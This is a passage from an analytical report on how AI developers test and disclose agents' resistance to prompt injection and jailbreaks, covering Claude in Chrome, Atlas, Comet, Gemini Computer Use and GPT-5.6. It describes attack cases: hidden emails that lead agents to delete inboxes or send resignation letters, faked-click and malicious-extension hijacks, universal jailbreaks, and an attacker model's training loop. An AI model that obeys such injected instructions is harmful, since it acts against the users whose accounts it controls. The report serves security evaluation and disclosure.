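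OpenAI wrote almost everything the public knows about this work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirmed the collaboration in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and referred readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's statement did the same. Neither statement included technical findings, whereas the two institutes had published a full report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* wrongly reported that OpenAI's engineers had first thought the flaws unexploitable, when OpenAI had attributed that view to CAISI. This error makes OpenAI look complacent, although it acted on the reported flaws within a day.

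## August 2025 to late 2026: Claude in Chrome and attack rates by surface

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. When Anthropic launched computer use in 2024, it had warned about prompt injection without saying how often attacks worked. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the announcement of the 2025 pilot, reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety mitigations and 11.2% with them.

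### The August 2025 pilot

The test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one of them, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for the inbox to be cleared out for "mailbox hygiene", and the unprotected agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the attacks, how many hours they spent, which Claude model they attacked or how many tries they had at each case. The 23.6% matches 29 of the 123 cases, but no whole number of cases gives 11.2%. Presumably Anthropic ran some cases more than once or left some out.

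A smaller "challenge" set covered four types of browser-specific attack, such as form fields that people can't see and instructions in a tab's title. The new mitigations cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. Five successes in 14 attempts would give 35.7%, and if the set was that small, the true rate after the mitigations could still be as high as 19%.

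Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude skipped most requests for confirmation. By default, users granted access site by site, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic therefore measured the 11.2% in a riskier configuration than most pilot users had, which is better than measuring it in a safer one. Anthropic published no figure for the default mode, so readers can't tell how many attacks the confirmations would have stopped.

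Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. It wrote that some vulnerabilities still needed fixing, that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of real browsing, and that it wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It also asked for testers whose set-ups were not sensitive, and advised them to keep the extension away from financial, legal and medical sites.

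Two days before the launch, Simon Willison had predicted that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks and called its approach the most open-eyed he had seen. But he didn't think it was reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good security decisions, which the default mode required them to do.

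Anthropic and Willison accept the same attack success rate but compare it with different things. Anthropic called it a meaningful improvement on its older computer use feature, regarded browser agents as inevitable, and wanted to learn from a small group first. Willison considered an attacker who can send the same email to a hundred people for almost nothing. If all hundred had agents in autonomous mode and the test was representative, about eleven agents would obey. Anthropic's argument justifies a pilot much better than a general release. Willison's standard is also hard to apply, because no finite test can show that protection is completely reliable.

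### From 11.2% to "less than 0.08%"

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan and published results from a new test. The test now used a program that tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported that attacks on its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards lowered the rates for three other Claude models to between 1.9% and 2.4%, so most of the gain came from the classifiers around the model.

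Each of these results comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a 1.4% rate is about 30 to 45 successes. Anthropic didn't publish the rate per environment, so those successes could all have come from one environment or from thirty different ones. It wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". The beta reached all paid plans on 18 December, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*.

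By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, in 2026, the automated browser test was no longer useful because almost no attack in it succeeded. Anthropic had professional red teamers look for new attacks, using Opus 4.7 as the target, and selected 129 environments that it kept out of the models' training. Each attack was tried ten times. With thinking on, a setting in which the model reasons in writing before acting, the system card reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios without safeguards and 3.9% with them. The scenario figures are the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can try again.

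Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives a still lower number. It puts the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the "current configuration" at less than 0.08%, but doesn't give the size of the attack set, the number of attempts, or whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario. The figure probably comes from the later system card for Claude Opus 5, for which Anthropic reran the 129 scenarios on Opus 4.8 with a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode. An attack succeeded in one scenario, and one success in 1,290 attempts is 0.078%. If that is the source, the rate per scenario was ten times higher, at 0.8%, and one in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6% for similar scenarios. The help page describes the attacks as a combination of known effective techniques, which fits the November program better than the red teamers' work, so Anthropic may have updated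 the number and kept the old description.

Anthropic made the extension generally available in late August 2026, and GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) covered the release on 27 August. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, added results for newer models.

| Published rate | Attack set | Attempts allowed | Safeguards active | What the rate counts |
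|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2%, August 2025, model not stated | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not stated | New mitigations, autonomous mode | Not stated |
| 1.4%, November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Program combining known techniques | 100 per environment | Improved classifiers | Attempts the model encountered |
| 0.5%, Opus 4.8 card | Red teamers' attacks in 129 environments | 10 per environment | Deployed safeguards, including probes | Attempts the model encountered (3.9% of scenarios) |
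| Under 0.08%, help page, Opus 4.8 | "Known effective attack techniques" | Not stated | "Current configuration" | Not stated |
| 0.3%, August 2026, Fable 5 | Red teamers' attacks, number not stated | Not stated | Probes and action classifier | Attacks that reached the model |

The decline across the first four rates can't be read as progress on a single measure, because Anthropic changed the model, the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards along the way. Changing the attacks alone can make a large difference. In the launch post, Opus 4.5 failed against the red teamers' attacks 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. Those safeguards had stopped more than four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked in the November test, but stopped only about one in twenty of the new ones. Skilled attackers could therefore have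 succeeded far more often in November than the published 1.4% suggested.

The rates of 1.4% in November and 16.7% in the later test aren't directly comparable either. Opus 4.5 ran without thinking in the first test and with it in the second, and Anthropic had to replace the model that graded the results. The new grader produces fewer false positives, though, so that change should have lowered the rate.

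Comparisons on the same attacks are much more informative. On the 129 scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, 0.5% with the safeguards deployed at its launch, and 0.08% with auto mode. That is progress against those attacks, but the red teamers had developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledges that the attacks may miss vulnerabilities specific to other models.

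### How the rates differ between surfaces

Anthropic's system cards have had separate sections for coding, computer use and browser use since at least the Opus 4.5 card. The Opus 4.8 card also covers a fourth surface, tool use, where an agent calls other software directly. Attackers given a hundred tries on that surface had a 9.6% chance of success against the model with thinking on and no extra safeguards. The table shows the other three surfaces, again with thinking on. The percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, and the brackets give the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

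| Surface and attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser, 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.5% (5 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

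With the safeguards customers get, Opus 4.8 had a lower attack success rate in the browser than in coding or computer use. VentureBeat singled out the browser as the surface where "the floor gives way", which is true of the model without safeguards. The weak spot was computer use, where safeguards made no significant difference to an attacker with 200 tries. This ranking is rough because people wrote the browser attacks, while Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, produced those for coding and computer use. The number of attempts also differed.

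Thinking also had opposite effects on different surfaces. Without it, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better in the browser, where 17.8% of attempts succeeded, and worse in coding, where 17.44% did. Customers can't assume that the figure for one setting roughly holds for the other.

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in coding across 200 attempts, compared with an attack success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt in a graphical interface. The coding result depended on the attacker as much as on the model. Anthropic later found that Shade, as supplied, couldn't break its latest models in coding at all, so it worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version, which broke Opus 4.7 in 60% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts.

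Newer models weren't always more robust. In computer use without safeguards, Opus 4.7 failed in one of 14 scenarios and Opus 4.8 failed in seven. Anthropic disclosed this plainly, placing Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in robustness. It also defended a slight regression in coding with safeguards on, saying the new balance between catching attacks and raising false alarms was better.

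For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a one-week bug bounty in which outside experts attacked the model directly and could adapt their attacks to it, though they didn't know which model it was. The bounty had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. The card doesn't give the number of participants or the hours they spent. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, with its excellent scores, while it was still setting up the equivalent bounty, the test most likely to find weaknesses specific to that model. It promised to add the results later.

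### What the cards for the newest models add

The Opus 5 card describes the tested configuration more exactly than its predecessors did. The browser test ran in the harness of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work, with auto mode on. Auto mode uses probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity, to look for injected instructions in incoming content. A classifier then checks each outgoing action and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says these two layers fail independently because one checks inputs and the other checks actions. The design is sensible, but the card doesn't report how often both fail together.

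The Decoder's bold headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on a test in which no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. The true attack success rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2.3%, and without safeguards attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129. The result also depends on which harness a customer has. According to the help page, the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session on some plans, while Enterprise customers keep the "classic experience" until an administrator turns Cowork on. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 0% applies to that older version.

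Results for Claude Mythos 5, which came out before Opus 5, show that robustness on one surface doesn't guarantee robustness on another. In the model's June 2026 card, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. But the Opus 5 card shows that 29.7% of browser attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards, making it hardly more robust there than Opus 4.8. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded.

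The executive summary of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again lists prompt injection among the tests. Anthropic also reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but those requests came from users, not injections. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable's safeguards can pass a task to a fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) wrote that every successful attack in the card's tests happened on the fallback model. A fallback might also explain why the August launch post gave an attack success rate of 0.3% for Fable 5 and zero for Mythos 5, although so few successes could also be chance. Anthropic wrote that it had checked Fable 5's failures by hand and that all were in low-severity scenarios.

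Anthropic released the next pair of models on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their card still has a separate section on prompt injection in agentic systems, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show.

As the measured attack rates fell, Anthropic gave the extension more freedom. In 2025, acting without approval was an experimental option, and the extension blocked financial sites. By late 2026, automatic approval was the default in the Cowork side panel, and Claude could open financial sites after asking. This partly addresses Willison's doubt that users would make good security decisions, because a classifier now makes most of those decisions. It also means that a person is less likely to catch the classifier's mistakes.

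### Flaws in the extension's own software

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported a way to trigger the extension without hiding instructions in a web page. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *Расширение Claude научили читать чужую почту*, a faked mouse click was enough. Software can mistake a click generated by a script for the user's own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, reported that the bypass took six lines of JavaScript, could make Claude perform tasks involving Gmail and calendars, and still worked after several warnings to Anthropic.

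A second flaw, BragJack, followed in September. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) listed Claude in Chrome and the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as affected. The user must install a malicious extension for the attack to work, but that extension needs only the permissions people usually give an ad blocker (Loupia, 2026, *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, in French). Some of the demonstrations could reach files, sensors and browser data, according to *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026).

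Anthropic's browser tests could not have found the July flaw, because they check whether the model obeys hostile text in a page it views. A faked click gives the model what looks like a genuine request from its user, so even a model that ignores every injected instruction would carry it out. Auto mode might not help much either, because the probes have no hidden instruction to detect and the classifier compares Claude's actions with the user's request, which here the attacker has triggered. A confirmation before a sensitive action could still stop some of the damage. The same reasoning probably applies to BragJack, to the extent that the malicious extension communicates with the assistant in the user's place. Finding flaws like these takes a conventional security review of the extension's code. Anthropic says on the help page that human researchers continuously probe for vulnerabilities,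 but does not say whether they examine that code.

The more Claude can reach, the more a malicious browser extension gains by hijacking it. Anthropic could fairly reply that the gain is smaller than it seems, because an extension with an ad blocker's permissions can already read and change the pages a user visits. But in November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed how an extension could use Claude Dispatch, a separate Anthropic product, to run code on the user's computer or on another computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude products, including Cowork, still have the underlying design, in which the browser can command a more powerful agent on the desktop.

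The definition of prompt injection in Anthropic's system cards excludes all of this. The cards define it as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, meaning the content an agent gets back when it reads a page or opens a file, and report rates only for attacks of that kind. The help page is a little broader, warning that new attacks may fall outside the company's evaluations and recommending a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts, but it doesn't mention other extensions as a danger.

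In the August launch post, Anthropic claimed more than its evidence supported. It wrote that its testing was meant to make sure the extension "is safe to use", but reported only prompt injection results. It mentioned neither the faked-click flaw nor a fix, although press reports of the flaw had appeared more than a month earlier. The figures support a narrower claim, that instructions hidden in web content very rarely hijacked the newest models in Anthropic's tests when the probes and the action classifier were on.

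## October 2025 to late 2026: agents with little or no published testing

Anthropic's figures for Claude in Chrome are far more detailed than what most developers publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, recorded what was public about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025 and found no safety test results for most of them.

### How researchers compiled the index

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to list 95 candidate products, then checked the list against other directories and with two experts on the Chinese industry. To qualify, a product had to meet their conditions for being an agent and be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming. It also needed some sign of impact, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30 products that qualified, 12 were chat applications, five were browser agents and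 13 were platforms for automating business tasks.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in all. To keep the judgements consistent, each researcher took particular fields and filled them in for every product. A second person reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 fields and settled them by discussion. They had GPT-5.2 search the web for possible errors and checked its suggestions by hand. They used only public information and did not test the agents.

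On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the developers their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Much of that period fell in the year-end holidays, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that it agreed with its entry. An empty field usually means that the researchers found nothing in their own search, not that the developer confirmed there was nothing to find.

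### What the index found

Eight of the fields concerned safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found agent-specific system cards for four agents: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

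The AI Agent Index grades autonomy on five levels. At level four the user only approves the agent's actions, and at level five the user can only watch. According to the index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy". Of these, the same four are the only ones whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model. He argued that behaviour critical to safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, and that few developers publish evaluations of these.

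Some of the counts depend on how strictly one reads the entries. The researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, which leaves seven, but they named only three with documented testing. ChatGPT agent seems to be one of the other four, since its index entry lists SecureBio's biological tests. HubSpot's Breeze may be another, because HubSpot named the firm that tried to break into its systems but did not publish the methods or results.

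The count of four system cards is also generous, because two of them are for models. The index's entry for Claude Code takes its safety evidence from the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5 and cites no separate card for the product. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is also a model and isn't among the AI Agent Index's 30 products, so it presumably counts towards one of Google's three entries.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), allows only a rough comparison. It covered 67 systems available in 2024, of which five had public information on internal safety evaluations and six on external ones. The counts in the 2025 edition are five and seven. Because that edition has fewer than half as many systems, the shares appear to rise from 7.5% to 17% for internal testing and from 9% to 23% for external testing. But the researchers changed most of the fields between editions,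 and the rise could come entirely from the choice of systems. The first index included 18 academic projects and found that most of the formally tested systems came from a few large companies, while the second concentrated on prominent products.

The index is of limited use for judging safeguards because it records whether a developer disclosed something, not whether the testing was adequate or supported the developer's conclusion. A developer can fill a field with one vague sentence, so readers have to consult the launch document itself to judge the quality of a disclosure. The index also stops at 31 December 2025, so it doesn't cover later agents such as Meta's Muse.

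### Google's computer use models

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use looks at screenshots and proposes clicks and keystrokes, mainly for web browsers. Google made it by further training its general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The index counts Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), published on 7 October, as one of the four agent-specific cards. But for ethics and safety evaluations, Google mostly refers readers to those it had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

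Google also says in the card that "specialist teams" did human red teaming and that evaluators independent of the model's developers did further checks. It does not give the number of testers, hours or attempts. Google introduces one passage as results from some of its internal safety evaluations, but the passage lists only risks and mitigations. One of the risks is prompt injection from websites, for which Google gives no success rate.

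In May, Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacked the general Gemini model, and wrote that this had greatly improved protection against prompt injections when the model used tools. Google didn't say in the October card whether it used the same system to test the new model, which takes in web pages as images.

The card describes the safeguards more fully than the tests. A monitor can block prohibited actions, certain sites are off limits, and the model should ask before it pays for something, sends a message or opens health records. Google's terms forbid developers from bypassing a required confirmation. Google does not report how often the model asks when it should, a figure OpenAI had published for Operator in January.

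Google also declared the model out of scope for its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for checking for severe risks, on the grounds that the model can only operate browser and mobile interfaces. That is a weak reason, because a browser can reach code editors, cloud servers and almost anything else with a web page. A better argument would have been that the extra training added no dangerous knowledge to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google doesn't make that argument in the card.

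Google gave far more detail about how it tested the model's abilities than about how it tested its safety. *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists the functions Google switched off for each benchmark, prints a full system prompt and names the emulated phone. For one benchmark, three people judged every task and the benchmark's organisers validated the result. Google explained that such detail was necessary because computer use evaluations are "sensitive to the agent's environment and system instructions", which is also true of safety evaluations.

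Google later built computer use into a general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and said it had trained the model to resist prompt injection. According to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*, Google published no research or red-team results to support this claim.

Google's developer documentation for Gemini 4 and the 3.x models describes an opt-in scanner that checks screenshots for hidden instructions. Developers can also override some of the safety policies. Two customers using the same Gemini 4 model may therefore have quite different protection, and an attack success rate would mean little unless Google stated whether the scanner was on. These models can operate desktops, so Google's 2025 reason for leaving computer use out of its framework doesn't apply to them.

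### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025, and has since retired it. Paying users could switch on an agent mode that clicked and typed for them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that it had done "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming", "as outlined in the ChatGPT agent system card".

The referenced card explains little about the testing. Its section on red teaming for prompt injection gives no hours, and the expert hours the card lists for biology total at most 85. OpenAI may well have done thousands of hours of testing, but readers can't tell what the testers attacked or how many of those hours were spent on Atlas.

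The configuration had also changed since July, when ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser on OpenAI's computers with ChatGPT's memory off. In Atlas, the agent worked in the user's own browser, where the user might already be signed in to email and a bank. OpenAI acknowledged that access to logged-in sites and browsing history brought new risks. It prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or reaching other programs on the computer. Users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, and it paused on sensitive sites unless the user was watching.

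These restrictions were sensible, and some made Atlas safer than its predecessor, but OpenAI published no attack success rate for the new combination. ChatGPT agent may also have changed since the July testing. According to its entry in the index, memory was off at launch, but the entry also lists access to chat history and stored memories, though that line may describe ChatGPT in general.

OpenAI wrote at launch that Atlas's safeguards would not stop every attack, and Fortune (2025) quoted its security chief, Dane Stuckey, calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Stuckey's long-term goal was for people to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison welcomed the admission but objected to the comparison, because an AI system doesn't face the social consequences that a friend would for abusing access to someone's browser. Fortune (2025)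 reported in December that, within weeks of the launch, several researchers had shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent.

That month OpenAI published its fullest account of the testing, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker revises the injection and retries it several times before settling on a final version. This is a demanding test because the attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which no outside attacker can do.

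In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent, which it rolled out to all Atlas users.

OpenAI also reported that the automated attacker had found strategies that neither its human red teamers nor outsiders had found. If the human campaign included the thousands of hours cited in the launch post, the testers had missed a class of attack that worked against the product despite all that time. This is a good argument for automated testing and against treating a large number of hours as a test result. The post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped.

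### Perplexity's Comet

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, is one of the most autonomous agents in the index. Staufer and colleagues wrote that once it has a task, it carries on without asking the user for approval. They found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but the researchers found no account of how it had tested Comet.

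Outsiders supplied some of the missing evidence. The browser company Brave found that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. In another attack, researchers used a crafted web address to extract data from services the user had connected. These findings show that Comet had weaknesses, but not whether it was weaker than Atlas, because nobody had run the same attacks on both under the same conditions.

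| Product and source | Testers | Hours or attempts | Configuration tested | Injection results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google's card | "Specialist teams" and independent evaluators | No figure | Relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro's evaluations; no harness given for further tests | No figure |
| Atlas, launch post | No details | "Thousands of hours" | Refers to the ChatGPT agent card | No figure |
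| Atlas, December post | Automated attacker and a human campaign | No figure | Atlas's browser agent; no version named | One worked example, no rate |
| Comet, the 2025 index | None found | None found | None found | No company results found; outside attacks succeeded |

### Whether a model's card covers the products built on it

There is a reasonable case for relying on the model's card. Training against jailbreaks and injections changes the model itself, so every product built on it benefits. Almost all 30 agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues accept that evaluators could save effort by concentrating on a handful of models. A small company that builds an agent on Claude has neither the money nor much reason to repeat Anthropic's tests for biological weapons. Findings about dangerous information in a model should carry over especially well, since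 a new button or menu doesn't add any information about viruses.

The argument is much weaker for how a model behaves under attack. In Google's own figures, OpenAI's scores differ widely between harnesses. OpenAI's agent scored 61.3% on the official leaderboard for the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, but OpenAI's model scored 44.3% when Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, tested it in Browserbase's own harness. On WebVoyager, another set of web tasks, the two scores were 87% and 61%. The harness may be only part of the explanation, because the dates and some of the tasks may also have differed. But when an agent's success at ordinary tasks can differ by 26 points between set-ups, there is little reason to expect its resistance to attack to stay the same.

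New tools create new ways in. CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT agent's sessions, for example, depended partly on flaws in the software around the model.

New permissions mostly change how much damage a successful attack can do. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction while signed out may only visit the wrong page, but if it is signed in to the user's email, it might forward private messages. The attack success rate in the model card could be accurate in both cases, yet users could learn very little from it about the danger.

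A model card can also make a product look worse than it is. Anthropic's safeguards stopped almost all the browser attacks that worked on Opus 4.8 alone. Claude in Chrome runs on Opus 4.8 with those safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent on the model may not have them, and should then expect an attack success rate closer to the one without safeguards.

A model's card can support claims about what the model knows, and perhaps about which requests it refuses. It supports a claim about prompt injection only when the product's configuration resembles the tested one. The document's contents matter more than its title. Anthropic's model cards are more informative about agents than Google's card for a model that only operates interfaces, because they give separate attack rates for each surface.

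Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies contribute to one agent. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers use it to build their own agents. OpenAI can't foresee all of these agents. HubSpot can restrict their tools and permissions but may see little of how customers use them, and customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms like this often leave customers to set up safeguards. HubSpot could at least test a few typical agents with the default settings and publish the results. These tests would not cover every customer's agent, but they would give customers a starting point that OpenAI's model cards can't.

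### Comparing one company with another

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that prompt-injection attacks hidden in content succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average. That is more than seven times Anthropic's figure of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser.

Each company chose its own attacks, and OpenAI's average covers different tests from Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, so the two numbers don't show that Anthropic's agents are seven times as safe. Changing the attacks can easily produce a gap this large, as Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.5 showed.

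Google had a good solution to this problem for ordinary tasks. Browserbase ran the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models in identical harnesses with the same prompts, and for WebVoyager it used the same websites on the same day. Google warned that companies' self-reported WebVoyager scores are hard to compare because each company runs the test at a different time and leaves out different tasks. The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is the public contest that CAISI analysed, in which people attacked 13 models. A buyer would still need similar tests of the finished products, with each company's safeguards on.

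Grades for whole companies don't solve the problem either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment. That fairly describes its biological testing, but an Atlas user could not have learned from it how often a hidden instruction succeeds.

### What a reporting standard would require

Researchers have already written most of the questions a developer would need to answer about its red teaming. For each system in the first index, Casper and colleagues asked who the external red teamers were, what access they had, what they did, the scale of their testing, and what they concluded. To answer in full, Google would have to describe its specialist teams and give their results, and OpenAI would have to break down its thousands of hours of testing by product and type of attack.

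STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological capability tests, would help less with these launches because a developer could follow it without reporting anything about prompt injection. Google's computer use card contains no chemical or biological tests of its own, so STREAM would apply to the Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluations and add nothing to the card. Developers need a similar standard for reporting attack tests on agents, covering the harness, tools, permissions, active safeguards and number of attempts.

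Staufer and colleagues think voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. However, developers could learn to satisfy a required form without disclosing much. Casper and colleagues declined to score developers partly because they worried that companies could game an index with perfunctory disclosures. If a form asked only for the number of testing hours, OpenAI could have satisfied it by writing "thousands" for Atlas. A form that asked how many of those hours testers spent attacking the released version while signed in to a real account would be harder to satisfy with an empty answer.

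## June to September 2026: GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the always-on agent dots

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI published system cards for its GPT-5.6 models and their successor, GPT-6 Astra, along with an appendix on dots, a product in which Astra works for a user around the clock. These documents contain many more attack results than OpenAI had published for Atlas. But most of the new figures are for emails, queries or computing time, and very few are for people or hours.

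### GPT-5.6 and UK AISI's universal jailbreaks

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. When OpenAI previewed Sol in June, it wrote that the model had not built a complete browser exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". It also said it was releasing Sol in phases partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. By then, OpenAI's jailbreak testing focused on hacking at least as much as on biology. UK AISI attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired them in response. As with ChatGPT agent, the testers could read OpenAI's policies and the monitoring model's reasoning. They could also see in real time how the classifiers labelled their messages, which a real attacker could not see.

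In every round of testing up to the launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests. Some worked on long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often developed a jailbreak in only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

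This roughly answers Stein-Perlman's question of how hard the next flaw is to find. Testers with this much access could probably find another jailbreak within hours, which isn't reassuring. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing UK AISI's expectation alongside its own claim that these safeguards were its "most robust yet". The card doesn't give the number of rounds or jailbreaks, or how long each one took, so readers can't tell whether the testers' work became harder as OpenAI fixed flaws.

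UK AISI had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June, with access much like UK AISI's. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. In the card, it doesn't name the organisations or give the number of people involved, hours worked or jailbreaks found.

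OpenAI was more precise about its automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using that jailbreak could solve 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI's repairs, though the zero applies only to that one jailbreak. Reporting the fix this way is useful because it gives the results before and after and shows that the attack was worth stopping.

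### How GPT-Red finds prompt injections

At launch, the card's prompt injection results came from sets of known attacks. Sol resisted nearly all the attacks on connectors and 91% of a stronger set aimed at search and other tools. On 3 August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to write new attacks. TechRepublic reported that hidden instructions in content the agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

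Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained the attacker by making it compete with several defending models:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender, such as a web search, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to post a password-like key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red gets one place to write, for example a single search result, email or file. It can't change the user's own instructions.
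3. GPT-Red tries a draft on the defender, sees how it reacts and revises the draft, often many times.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack and earns a reward if it works. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
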